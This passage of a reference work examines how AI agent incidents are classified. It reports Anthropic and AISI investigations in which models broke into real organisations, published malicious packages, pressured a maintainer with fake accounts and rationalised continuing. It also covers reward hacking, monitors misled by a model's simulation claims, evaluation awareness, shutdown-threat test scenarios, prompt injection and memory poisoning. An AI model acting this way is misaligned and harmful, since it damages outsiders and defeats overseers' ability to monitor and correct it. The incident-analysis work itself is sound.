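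People disagree even on simpler judgements. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) measured how closely people agreed on which incidents matched a question about injuries from autonomous vehicles. Pairs of human raters averaged a kappa of 0.56, well below the 0.88 that MAST's developers reached using records of the agents' actions.

Coders also differ in how often they mark intent as uncertain. Slattery and colleagues coded 35 per cent of risks from published frameworks as intentional, 35 per cent as unintentional and about 30 per cent as "other". The automated classifier coded intent as "other" in only 12 of the 988 incidents, or about 1 per cent.

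Some of that gap is natural, because an incident is more specific than a general risk. But 1 per cent is hard to reconcile with Pittaras and McGregor's observation that outsiders seldom know the exact causes of AI incidents. The figure is probably so low because the field is defined by how a source presents the event. Journalists usually present harm as either intentional or unintentional, so the classifier can choose one even when no one has established which is correct.

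### What news reports leave out

Most entries in these databases depend on public accounts, and the evidence that would establish an agent's intent is usually private. A journalist can report that a database was deleted and quote the company's apology, but will rarely have the agent's full instructions, the web pages it read or its reasoning before the deletion. In a talk abstract for a NIST workshop, Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University identified reliance on second-hand accounts and a lack of information about the systems as weaknesses of current AI incident records.

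Official documents help, but they don't always establish cause. Atherton and McGregor prefer court filings, regulators' notices and company disclosures where available, though they warn that an institution can be authoritative about what it did and still protect itself when explaining who was responsible. OpenAI's account of how it had trained its agents is a useful exception.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes how formal reporting systems in aviation, healthcare and industry gather extensive data on accidents and near misses. Investigators can then classify causes at several levels, from unsafe supervision to the organisation's own processes. The AI databases have similar aims but much poorer data. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses, and Atherton and McGregor normally exclude failures confined to testing, where developers can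 examine an agent most closely.

The Hugging Face entry shows how long better evidence can take to appear. Editors created it on 22 July 2026, the day after OpenAI took responsibility. METR published its study of the agents' reasoning five weeks later, and according to the AI Incident Database, another group, Parse, published a technical reconstruction on 25 September. Editors can attach such reports to the existing entry, but codes assigned from the July coverage will stay the same unless someone codes the incident again. MIT plans to reclassify the whole database with a better model and revised instructions, but for most incidents the input will be the same news reports.

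## What evidence separates misalignment, manipulation and error in a real case?

Better evidence can change how people classify an agent failure even when nobody disputes what the agent did. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Anthropic judged this closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment (the harness is the software that runs the test). On 9 September, its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* attributed the same actions to two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when it could cause harm.

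### Four break-ins during tests

The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret. Irregular, an outside company, had built the exercises. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The prompts didn't specify which systems were in scope, and the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its products. By September, the company knew of four incidents:

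- Claude Mythos 5 found a document telling a fictional company's staff to install a Python package that didn't exist. It published malicious code under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked a security company's credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter that company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the secret on its assigned target, then attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It did this in four separate runs. In one of them it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
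- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It scanned nearby addresses and broke into another company's system, but stopped after recognising the company's name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run, and also broke into an outsider's machine.

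Anthropic found the Opus 4.6 case in August and has given it only a preliminary assessment. The model never said its environment was simulated, but it usually assumed that the machines it attacked were part of the exercise.

### Why Anthropic first blamed the set-up

In July, Anthropic reasoned that its prompt had misled the models. They had been asked to attack something and had no reason to expect the real internet, so they believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were simulated. The company saw no sign of a model pursuing its own goal. It was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it realised its target was real.

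The July report already contained some of the evidence against this explanation. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay", but then concluded again that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but carried on.

Anthropic had identified the three incidents only six days before publishing. In September, it wrote that it should have been more cautious in July, because its only evidence of what the models believed was what they had said. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) had already repeated the inference on 30 July, reporting that Mythos 5 had uploaded the package "believing it was part of a simulation".

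### Testing what Mythos 5 believed

The researchers first reread Mythos 5's written reasoning. After almost three quarters of its actions, the model described what it had found as part of the simulation. It clearly identified evidence as coming from the real internet only three times, about 1 per cent of the time. The researchers then showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result without the rest of the record and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79 per cent of the results as real.

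Anthropic treats this gap as evidence of bias, but part of it may have been reasonable. The fresh copies had not read a prompt saying there was no internet access. A model that has read one has some reason to doubt signs that it does have access.

Follow-up questions give better evidence. The researchers cut the record off at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88 per cent of answers. That share fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was close to zero when it published the package at around action 1,400. The misleading prompt can't explain the fall, because the prompt stayed the same while signs that the internet was real accumulated.

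Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of ordinary answers, but in 27 per cent when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not see. When it acknowledged some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it switched to saying that the environment was certainly simulated in 56 per cent of cases. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent. Anthropic warns that changes in wording affected the answers, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

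The most informative method was resampling, in which the researchers edited what the model could see at a chosen point in the record and ran it forward repeatedly from there. Just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, they added details suggesting that the internet was real, such as genuine-looking certificate information. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45 per cent, the same as before.

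If the attack had depended only on a sincere belief in the simulation, weakening that belief should have made attacks rarer. Certainty did make a difference. When the researchers inserted a line stating that a host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued with the original upload, although in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it. It was therefore willing to act despite serious doubt about whether it would hurt someone, which is recklessness rather than an honest mistake.

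Anthropic also used interpretability tools, including one that turns the model's internal activity into short written descriptions. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated, these descriptions indicated that something was real. Among 2,430 answers in which it called its actions harmless, 103 showed a stable sign of rationalisation. But the descriptions can include made-up details, and one such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise a text that argues for continuing. Anthropic calls this evidence weak, and the new classification does not depend on it.

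### The other models failed differently

When asked whether its target was a real company, Opus 4.7 answered yes 89 per cent of the time, but it also said 75 per cent of the time that it was authorised to be there. It assumed that the company had some arrangement with the organisers, because the names matched and the company could be reached from the exercise network.

Its behaviour depended on that assumption. In re-runs of the unedited record, it acted against the real company about 69 per cent of the time. A domain record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference (67 per cent). A banner on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate to 23 per cent, and in almost all of those cases the agent only read information and changed nothing. A note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

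This was partly an error about permission. But only 1.5 per cent of re-runs included any reasoning about who owned the system or had authorised access. When the researchers asked who had given permission, the model answered every time that nobody had. The question was leading, because it also asked what the model should do if it couldn't name a specific grant of permission. Still, Opus 4.7 reached the right answer without new facts once it considered the question, which supports Anthropic's judgement that it was reckless.

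The internal research model was more careful. After losing its target, it spent about 50,000 tokens (fragments of text, mostly shorter than a word) reasoning about whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. Its reasoning treated 31 per cent of the evidence from this period as pointing to a real system, while a fresh copy of the model treated 66 per cent that way. When the researchers replayed the deliberation, the model concluded in 75 per cent of runs that the internet was simulated.

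The replays also undermined the encouraging sign from July, when the research model recognised the company and stopped. That single run had made the model look reliably cautious, but in re-runs from the same moment it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, the model would more likely than not have stopped within 130 actions. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

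### When is a false belief an honest one?

A false belief can come from misleading information or from faulty reasoning about good information. Bayes' rule separates the two. Let S mean that the systems are simulated, R that they are real, and e a new piece of evidence:

P(S | e) / P(R | e) = [P(S) / P(R)] × [P(e | S) / P(e | R)]

The left side is the odds of a simulation after seeing the evidence. The first factor on the right is the odds before seeing it, which Anthropic's false statement about internet access raised. The second is how many times more likely the evidence is in a simulation than in reality. If someone misleads an agent at the start, it can weigh every observation correctly and still be wrong. Biased reasoning distorts the second factor, usually in the direction that lets the agent continue.

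In a separate incident in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Mythos 5 when the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project. It created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting the change. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model often called the maintainer simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. A human developer who uses such assistants would have the same file, so the second factor is close to 1 and the odds shouldn't change.

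The AISI team compiled 15 types of clearly invalid argument and counted how often each model used them when asked whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 used them most often, even more than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Every invalid argument also favoured a simulation, whereas a model that reasoned badly but impartially should sometimes make mistakes in the other direction. The maintainer was in fact real, though, which may have made bad arguments for a simulation easier to spot than bad arguments for reality.

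Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was finishing the assigned task. They also edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on during the attack, adding details indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope. With 16, it still attacked in every run. Even when the summary also included a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

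A model's reasoning can be biased without the model lying. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, though some of its answers contradicted each other and so couldn't all have been honest reports. An agent can sincerely hold a false belief that it reached because the truth would have meant giving up. Better information alone may not help such an agent, because it is likely to explain the information away.

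### Four counterfactual tests

These experiments suggest a more general method, in which an investigator re-runs an agent from a point in its record with one thing changed and compares how often the harm occurs. Four changes separate most of the causes.

| Change | If the harm stops | If the harm continues | What remains ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the third party's input | The input was a necessary cause, so manipulation is likely | The agent had another reason to act | The input may also have contained harmless facts that the agent needed |
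| Correct the false belief | The agent needed the belief in order to act | The belief was not the real reason | The belief may have been an honest error or a product of bias |
| State that the action is not authorised | The agent would have obeyed a clear limit | The agent knowingly breaks limits, so misalignment is likely | A recent reminder may work only briefly |
| Remove the set-up fault | The fault gave the agent either the opportunity or the reason | The agent's disposition is enough in that setting | Removing the opportunity doesn't test the disposition |

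Suppose an agent has deleted a customer database after reading a web page with hidden instructions. The investigator removes the hidden text and runs the agent again. If the agent leaves the database alone, the text caused the deletion. If it deletes the database in 90 per cent of runs with the text and 20 per cent without it, the outsider made the harm more likely, but the agent was already dangerous. Anthropic's account of its incidents includes no instructions from outsiders, so an investigator would have had nothing to remove. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the nearest equivalent would be to remove the messages that agents had received from one another. None of the four changes identifies misuse, but an investigator can usually check for it by reading what the user asked for.

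Correcting a false belief is the easiest test to misread, because an agent can pass it even if it formed the belief by discounting good evidence. The internal research model had formed its belief this way, yet when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, it backed off in every run, as an agent that had made an honest mistake would. When they showed it only unambiguous evidence, it gave up the real targets and always went looking for simulated ones.

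An investigator therefore has to ask how the agent came to hold the belief. It helps to check whether a fresh copy interprets the same evidence differently, whether the mistakes all favour continuing, and whether the belief gets stronger after the agent commits itself. The investigator could also change what the agent stands to lose. When Anthropic told the research model that it could abandon a broken task without penalty, the model did so in every run within four turns of losing its target. The next step would be to test whether a model with this option also judges the evidence more accurately. If it does, the pressure to finish was distorting its judgement.

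The authorisation test worked well for Opus 4.7, but its results depend on timing. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of re-runs when Anthropic reminded it of the permitted scope immediately before its next action, but in only 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier. An investigator who used only the immediate reminder might conclude that the model had simply lacked a clear rule. The delayed reminder shows that the model can be told the rule and still return to the attack within a few turns, so investigators should try both.

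An investigator testing whether the set-up caused an incident learns more by correcting whatever might have given the agent an innocent reason to act, such as the false statement about internet access, than by removing the access itself. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet. That is almost certainly correct, but isolation would also have stopped a misaligned agent.

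The AISI incident can be loosely compared with Anthropic's tests, where the internet connection was accidental, though the exercises were different. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 still took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. An accidental connection was therefore not essential to this kind of behaviour. AISI also accepted that its own design choices had "to some degree" enabled the incident, as The Record reported.

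Anthropic's two assessments are partly compatible. In September the company still called the misconfiguration the proximate cause, but added that the misconfiguration had exposed a second failure, in the models. If it had been filling in a form that allowed only one cause, it would have had to leave one of these out. In July the company had wrongly taken the misconfiguration as a reason to think the models had behaved acceptably.

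### How far to trust the results

Much of this evidence comes from the models themselves, and their stated reasons can mislead anyone who relies mainly on them to classify an incident. When Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 record to an automated monitor, it flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the model's references to a simulation led it to treat the actions as having no real consequences. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions, prompts and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

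Resampling relies less on self-reports but has other problems. Each re-run starts from a record that may already contain harmful actions, and the model may continue partly because of them. A second model makes up the results of the first model's commands, and automated graders classify most of what the first model does. Nobody could check the graders in full. Anthropic trusts the comparisons between conditions more than the absolute rates, since a grader that is too strict or too lenient in one condition will usually be so in the other.

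Any safe replication has to be a simulation, so a model that says its surroundings are fake is correct in the replication. In Anthropic's replication of the capture-the-flag tests, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, and in all of those runs it treated either the environment or the people in it as fake. AISI left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of its reconstruction of the incident because the model was too aware of the simulation. In a separate AISI test, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated.

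A model can also behave better because it suspects it is being tested. Later Anthropic models attacked much less often than Mythos 5 in AISI's scenarios, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the scenarios tested alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much the models' alignment improved. cheema (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the problem may be growing. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

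Outsiders can rarely run these tests, which require the full record, the same version of the model and often its internal activations. Two of the three organisations in the July report had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet been able to reach the third. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, but it withheld the others in July to protect the organisations affected.

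Only the developer can examine training. Anthropic disclosed that it trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one without certain exercises that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible. It now considers that choice a mistake. In a later experiment that supports this view, a version trained with more exercises of this kind averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, against 4.1 for the released model. This is good evidence that the fault lay partly in the model's learned dispositions, although Anthropic found no single root cause.

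The company was judging its own product. Its September assessment is more credible than its July one because the revision reflected worse on the company, but the company also chose the methods and decided what to publish. AISI's findings about Mythos 5 are useful support because they come from a different incident and largely agree. But AISI worked closely with Anthropic and had its own reasons to care how blame was divided between the model and the test.

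METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks, and AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. METR had apparently not published its findings by early December 2026. What METR can examine and publish depends on the terms of access, as its other recent reviews of Anthropic show. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own document, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The agreement on the incidents is broader, since it covers transcripts from outside the incident period and lets Anthropic's staff share confidential information. Other researchers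 will be able to check METR's conclusions only if METR can publish enough of the evidence.

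## Which framework best separates the causes when all are given the same cases?

An investigator may establish what caused an agent failure and then find that the classification scheme has no category for it. ATT&CK and ATLAS describe attackers, while accident methods mostly describe systems that go wrong. Several newer schemes are intended to cover both.

### Attacks on AI and harm from AI

In their May 2026 proposal for NIST, Raunak and Cihon divided AI incidents into two categories. In "AI under attack", an adversary compromises the security of an AI system, for example through prompt injection, poisoned training data or theft of the model. In "AI-induced" incidents, nobody has compromised the system's security, and the harm comes from misuse, such as a criminal getting a model's help with a bioweapon, or from malfunction.

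The proposal therefore has separate categories for manipulation and misuse. But its malfunction category includes both hallucination and reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. An agent that invented a fact would get the same label as one that knowingly emptied a database to pass a storage check.

It is also unclear what counts as an attack. Raunak and Cihon's heading requires an adversary, but the working definition beneath it covers anything that jeopardises, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, the systems it enables or the information stored on them. An agent that deleted such information by mistake could fit that definition, even with no adversary involved.

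In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA count an agent's breach of its operator's limits as a control incident only if the actions were uninstructed. In a footnote, they count actions as instructed if they result from prompt injection or from a backdoor deliberately built into the model. The agencies do not treat either one as the primary cause of a control incident.

The word "primary" allows for mixed cases. If an agent obeys a planted instruction and then takes another serious action that nobody asked for, that action can still make the event a control incident. The limits can also be implicit, so the definition covers harmful shortcuts that nobody thought to forbid. The definition does not refer to what the agent knew.

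### Drift and hijacking

Cisco, a maker of network equipment, published a taxonomy of AI risks in December 2025. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, defined its 19 top-level "objectives" as attackers' goals. Nine months later, Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* introduced a new objective that needs no attacker, Agentic Autonomy Failures. It has three parts:

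- Excessive agency: the agent exceeds the authority it was given.
- Goal drift: the agent changes course on its own, for instance by adding unauthorised work or substituting a different goal.
- Reward hacking: the agent games a measure of success, or takes a shortcut it was told not to take.

Cisco classifies a failure as goal drift when an agent adopts a materially different goal "without an identifiable external instruction". If a user, attacker, tool or poisoned document introduced the new goal, Cisco classifies the failure as goal hijacking. It separates the two because they need different controls.

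Cisco has also written detailed rules for applying these labels to an agent's whole course of action. The rules distinguish a brief deviation that the agent corrects by itself from one that continues until it does harm, and an agent that stops only because its user intervened does not count as having corrected itself. Restoring lost data may remove the label for the outcome, but the breach of authority stays on record. The Replit agent's deletion of data would therefore still count as a breach, even though the restore function worked. Cisco classifies that deletion as excessive agency, and the Hugging Face intrusion as both reward hacking and excessive agency.

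Those two labels agree with METR's finding that the agents wanted to influence the scorer and knew they were out of bounds. But "excessive agency" can include both an agent that knew about a limit and one that misunderstood it. The new categories are also at a level of the taxonomy that Cisco created for attackers' goals, so anyone counting objectives has to remember that one objective no longer implies an attacker.

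### The agent as an insider

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that the US government should treat AI models in sensitive work as possible insider risks because, like an employee who steals files, they don't have to break in. In 2012 a federal task force defined insider threat as the danger that people will use their authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security, which includes harm through carelessness or honest mistakes. But most official definitions refer to a person, so existing programmes may not cover an AI model.

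The insider model fills a gap in ATT&CK, which focuses on external adversaries. But a definition based on authorised access is too broad to separate causes, because an agent with that access could have deleted the customer database for any of the four reasons. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, uses a narrower definition, in which an insider betrays trust by exploiting legitimate access, or intending to, for unauthorised purposes. The article suggests replacing "person" with "entity" to include AI. An agent that thought it was clearing out a test copy would fall outside this definition.

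Security teams also subdivide insiders. SANS distinguishes malicious employees from those who make mistakes, such as emailing a document to the wrong Sarah because of auto-complete, and from victims of attacks such as phishing. It says organisations manage these groups differently. The groups correspond well to misalignment, error and manipulation. In misuse, the malicious insider is the agent's human user.

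The insider analogy works for access and permission, but less well for what restrains people. SC Media, a security trade publication, says human insiders were manageable because each had one identity, worked at human speed, had a career and reputation to lose, and behaved in recognisable patterns. It argues that agents have none of these features, since they often share accounts and work around the clock at machine speed. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says agents inside a company combine "the hard parts of both" insider and outsider threats, because they have broad access and can act at a large scale.

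Motive is harder to carry over from human attackers to AI agents. ISACA's *The unwitting accomplice behind the modern insider threat* argues that AI systems need no motive to cause catastrophe, only conditions such as excessive permissions and poor oversight. That is true of errors, but *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which compared a safety argument with British guidance on insiders, observes that an agent without motivation may not scheme at all. An investigator therefore needs some account of what the agent was trying to do, even if "motive" is an awkward word for it.

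### Testing the fraud triangle on agents

In criminology's "fraud triangle", fraud requires a pressure, an opportunity, and a rationalisation that lets people reconcile the act with their view of themselves. *AM-BENCH* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts this framework to test when agents choose to cause harm rather than fail, without an attacker or a harmful request.

The adapted framework replaces pressure with threats to five things that a goal-directed agent might protect: its continued operation, its current goal, its reasoning ability, its tools and its resources. For opportunity, it uses seven kinds of misconduct, including deception, sabotage and getting around safety controls. Combining the five threats with seven industries gives 35 scenarios. In one, an agent called ARGUS reviews insurance claims and learns that an adjuster wants it shut down for raising false alarms. ARGUS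 is also processing that adjuster's expenses, and could retaliate by flagging them as suspicious.

The researchers ran each scenario 25 times on each of ten models, or 875 runs per model. Another model judged the responses, and its verdicts on misconduct agreed with a human expert's at a kappa of 0.79 on a sample of 105. The researchers counted ambiguous responses, which were rare, as good behaviour. They then removed the threat, the opportunity or both. The table shows the percentage of runs with misconduct for four of the models.

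| Model | Neither | Opportunity only | Threat only | Threat and opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3 | 34.5 | 34.9 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.7 | 35.1 | 14.1 | 54.6 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.8 | 20.2 | 5.0 | 18.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Threat and opportunity both seem to contribute to misbehavior in these agents, but neither seems necessary. If both were necessary, removing either would bring the rate close to zero, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro still misbehaved in about a third of runs, and GPT-5.4 nano did slightly worse without the threat. However, removing the planted opportunity did not remove every opportunity, since the agents still had tools such as email.

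Zhang and colleagues replaced rationalisation with "reasoning", because an agent may act without understanding the situation. Their judge checked whether the agent noticed the threat, noticed the opportunity, recognised that taking it would be wrong, and justified its choice. They interpret the presence of all four as pointing to a failure of values. If only some are present, they suggest that the agent may have lacked ability or that its written reasoning may not reflect its real process. This check is the closest AM-Bench comes to separating misalignment from error.

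Gemini 3 Flash showed full reasoning in only 30 per cent of responses. If that figure and its 54.6 per cent misconduct rate cover the same runs, at least 45 per cent of its misconduct occurred without full reasoning. But the agent could still have been misaligned in some of those runs. An agent that has persuaded itself that a harmful act is proper will not recognise it as wrong, so it gets only partial marks for reasoning, as does an agent that failed to understand the issue. Claude Mythos 5, which reasoned its way into believing that its targets were simulated, could easily be marked this way.

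Rationalisation may therefore be worth keeping as a category. *SchemeArena* (2026), another test of agents, has criteria for several forms of it, such as citing professional standards to justify a misaligned action or a deadline to justify skipping a procedure.

The choice of threats also limits what AM-Bench can explain. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were stuck on tasks that many of them thought impossible, and Anthropic's models had lost targets or could not find the secret. Zhang and colleagues say these incidents point to other factors, including task difficulty, which they did not test. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark with more than 1,500 test cases, uses pressure, incentive, opportunity and conflict, a broader set of conditions. An agent that deletes a database to pass a storage check is under pressure in the ordinary sense, even if nothing threatens the agent.

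### Five deletions in six schemes

The four versions of the deleted database, and a fifth with mixed causes, allow a direct comparison of the schemes. In the fifth, text on a web page tells the agent to delete one customer's records, and the agent obeys. It then finds that the disk still fails the storage check, so it deletes the whole live database to pass, even though it knows its instructions forbid this. An outsider prompted the first deletion, but nobody asked for the second, which did most of the damage.

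The coding below is this reference's own, and none of the schemes' creators has endorsed it. It assumes the coder knows all the facts, so it tests the categories, not the investigation. Each event gets every code the scheme allows, and a blank counts as a code. The planted text is in plain view, so ATT&CK's entry on invisible characters doesn't apply.

| Scheme | Manipulation | Misuse | Misalignment | Error | Mixed | Different codes |
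|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK | Data Destruction | Data Destruction | Data Destruction | Data Destruction | Data Destruction | 1 |
| ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection; destruction via agent tool | Direct prompt injection; destruction via agent tool | Destruction via agent tool | Destruction via agent tool | Indirect prompt injection; destruction via agent tool | 3 |
| Microsoft | Cross-domain prompt injection | No clear match | Prioritisation leading to user safety issues | Misinterpretation of instructions | Cross-domain prompt injection; prioritisation | 5 |
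| MIT causal taxonomy | Other, intentional | Human, intentional | AI, intentional | AI, unintentional | Other, intentional | 4 |
| VERIS | External actor, hacking | Internal actor, misuse | Internal actor, misuse | Internal actor, error | External hacking; internal misuse | 4 |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Not a control incident | Not a control incident | Control incident | Control incident | Control incident | 2 |

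The ATT&CK row follows the usual practice of coding what happened to the data. MITRE's entry for the technique, *Data Destruction* (2019), begins with "Adversaries may destroy data", and its examples are hacking groups, their campaigns and the software they use. If the entry is read strictly as covering only adversaries, misalignment and error would get no code, and the count would rise to two.

ATLAS does better because MITRE gave prompt injection separate sub-techniques for text that reaches a model through a web page or database and for prompts that a user types directly. Coding misuse as direct injection is generous, since a user who is already allowed to give the agent orders doesn't need to trick it. MITRE also has a technique for adversaries who launch their own agents, and warns in its description that the agent's autonomy represents "a loss of control for the adversary". But ATLAS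 has no code for cases where that loss of control happens, so the mixed deletion looks like manipulation alone.

Microsoft's perfect score overstates how well its taxonomy separates the causes. Bryan and colleagues' example of bad prioritisation, an agent that emptied a database to make room, almost describes the misaligned deletion. The error case fits its category less closely, because the agent misread the system rather than its instructions. Cisco's taxonomy could also separate all five, but only because the misaligned agent happened to be gaming a check. If that agent had ignored a known limit instead, its behaviour would probably fall under excessive agency, which is also the nearest label for the error case.

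The MIT score depends on two favourable choices: reading "intentional" as harm that the agent foresaw, and using "other" when an outsider acts through an AI. If "intentional" instead means that people designed the system to do harm, misalignment and error fall into the same category and the count drops to three.

The table treats the agent as an actor in VERIS. If the coder treats it as a tool instead, the misaligned deletion merges with error rather than misuse, and the count stays at four. Analysts who convert existing ATT&CK codes to VERIS will get a worse result. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense maps ATT&CK's Data Destruction technique to malware actions and loss of availability, so the converted record of an honest mistake could list malware when there was none.

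### Who directed the agent, and what did it know?

Two facts explain most of these differences: who directed the harmful act, and what the agent believed it was doing. ATT&CK records neither. ATLAS records how an instruction arrived, which helps only when there was an instruction. The MIT taxonomy covers both coarsely, and Microsoft's covers both through its individual failure modes.

The October definition uses only the first fact, and reduces it to whether anyone directed the act. "Uninstructed" separates manipulation from misalignment and error, but not from misuse, because a person wanted the harm in both manipulation and misuse. It also doesn't separate misalignment from error, since nobody told either agent to delete live data. The agencies needed a test for when a developer has lost control of an agent, and the term provides one. But it is misleading if readers take it to mean that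 the agent knew better.

It can also classify similar errors differently depending on who made them. Consider a company that loses a database because its live server was mistaken for a test copy. If the agent made the mistake, the deletion was uninstructed. If an engineer made it and ordered the agent to delete the live server, the agent followed its operator's direction, so there is no control incident.

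Most of the schemes have even more trouble with recklessness. The MIT taxonomy would group the agent that ignored "production" in the server's name with cases of error, and a coder using Microsoft's taxonomy might label both as misinterpretation. Both schemes would then lose a distinction that Anthropic's investigators needed to describe their own models.

### Recording more than one cause

The mixed deletion shows why a single label isn't enough. If each event could have only one code, the coder would have to choose between the planted text and the agent's decision to go further, and readers would learn about only one of them. Microsoft's count would fall from five to four and VERIS's from four to three.

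Nickerson and colleagues' definition of a taxonomy gives each object exactly one characteristic in each dimension, which the mixed deletion seems to break. The solution is to classify harmful actions instead of whole events. Let d(a) be whoever directed action a, and k(a) what the agent believed it was deleting. The code for an event x is then a set:

F(x) = {(d(a), k(a)) : a is a harmful action in x}.

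Plain manipulation gives {(outsider, live)}. The mixed deletion gives {(outsider, live), (nobody, live)}, because the outsider directed the loss of one customer's records and nobody directed the loss of the rest. Misuse, misalignment and error each give a different set, so two dimensions separate all five deletions. The October definition would also produce three codes instead of two if analysts marked each action as instructed or uninstructed.

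A list of actions still doesn't show how one cause affected another. The planted text might have had nothing to do with the larger deletion, or it might have led the agent to treat deleting customers' data as now acceptable. Re-running the agent without the text would help distinguish these possibilities. If the larger deletion no longer happens, the text was a necessary cause of damage that its author never requested.

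In all five versions, somebody gave the agent permission to delete live data, so listing "excessive permissions" as a cause would not help distinguish them. The record should include it as a condition that made the harm possible, separate from whatever led the agent to act.

### When nobody finds an attacker

Cisco's test for goal drift depends on whether an outside instruction is "identifiable", which partly reflects the evidence available to investigators. If the page with the planted instruction has disappeared, or the company never logged what the agent read, a manipulated agent can look as if it drifted.

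Microsoft's red team found that when an adversary plants misleading data early in a session, neither the data nor any later step may look clearly abnormal. Detecting the attack required analysing the whole session, which most of the systems they tested did not do. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. In one experiment that Chu cites, attackers using only ordinary queries inserted false memories with a 98.2 per cent success rate. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey of 116 papers tests attacks that build up across sessions, so there is little basis for estimating how many such attacks an investigation would miss.

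A failed search for planted instructions is weaker evidence of misalignment than it may seem. Suppose investigators have ruled out misuse and consider manipulation, misalignment and error equally likely. They then search for planted instructions with a method that detects 60 per cent of them. If they find nothing, the probability of manipulation falls from 33 to about 17 per cent, while misalignment and error each rise to about 42 per cent. Misalignment is still less likely than not. Even if a perfect search found nothing, the probability of misalignment would rise only to 50 per cent, because error would remain equally likely.

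Backdoors make instructions harder to find. NIST, NSA and CISA count the actions of a deliberately backdoored model as instructed, but the instruction may be in the model's training and leave no text in the incident record. A company that rents a model usually can't inspect its training. It can accurately record that it found no outside instruction and describe where it looked, but labeling the failure "uninstructed" or "goal drift" would go beyond that evidence.

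## How does the label change the response?

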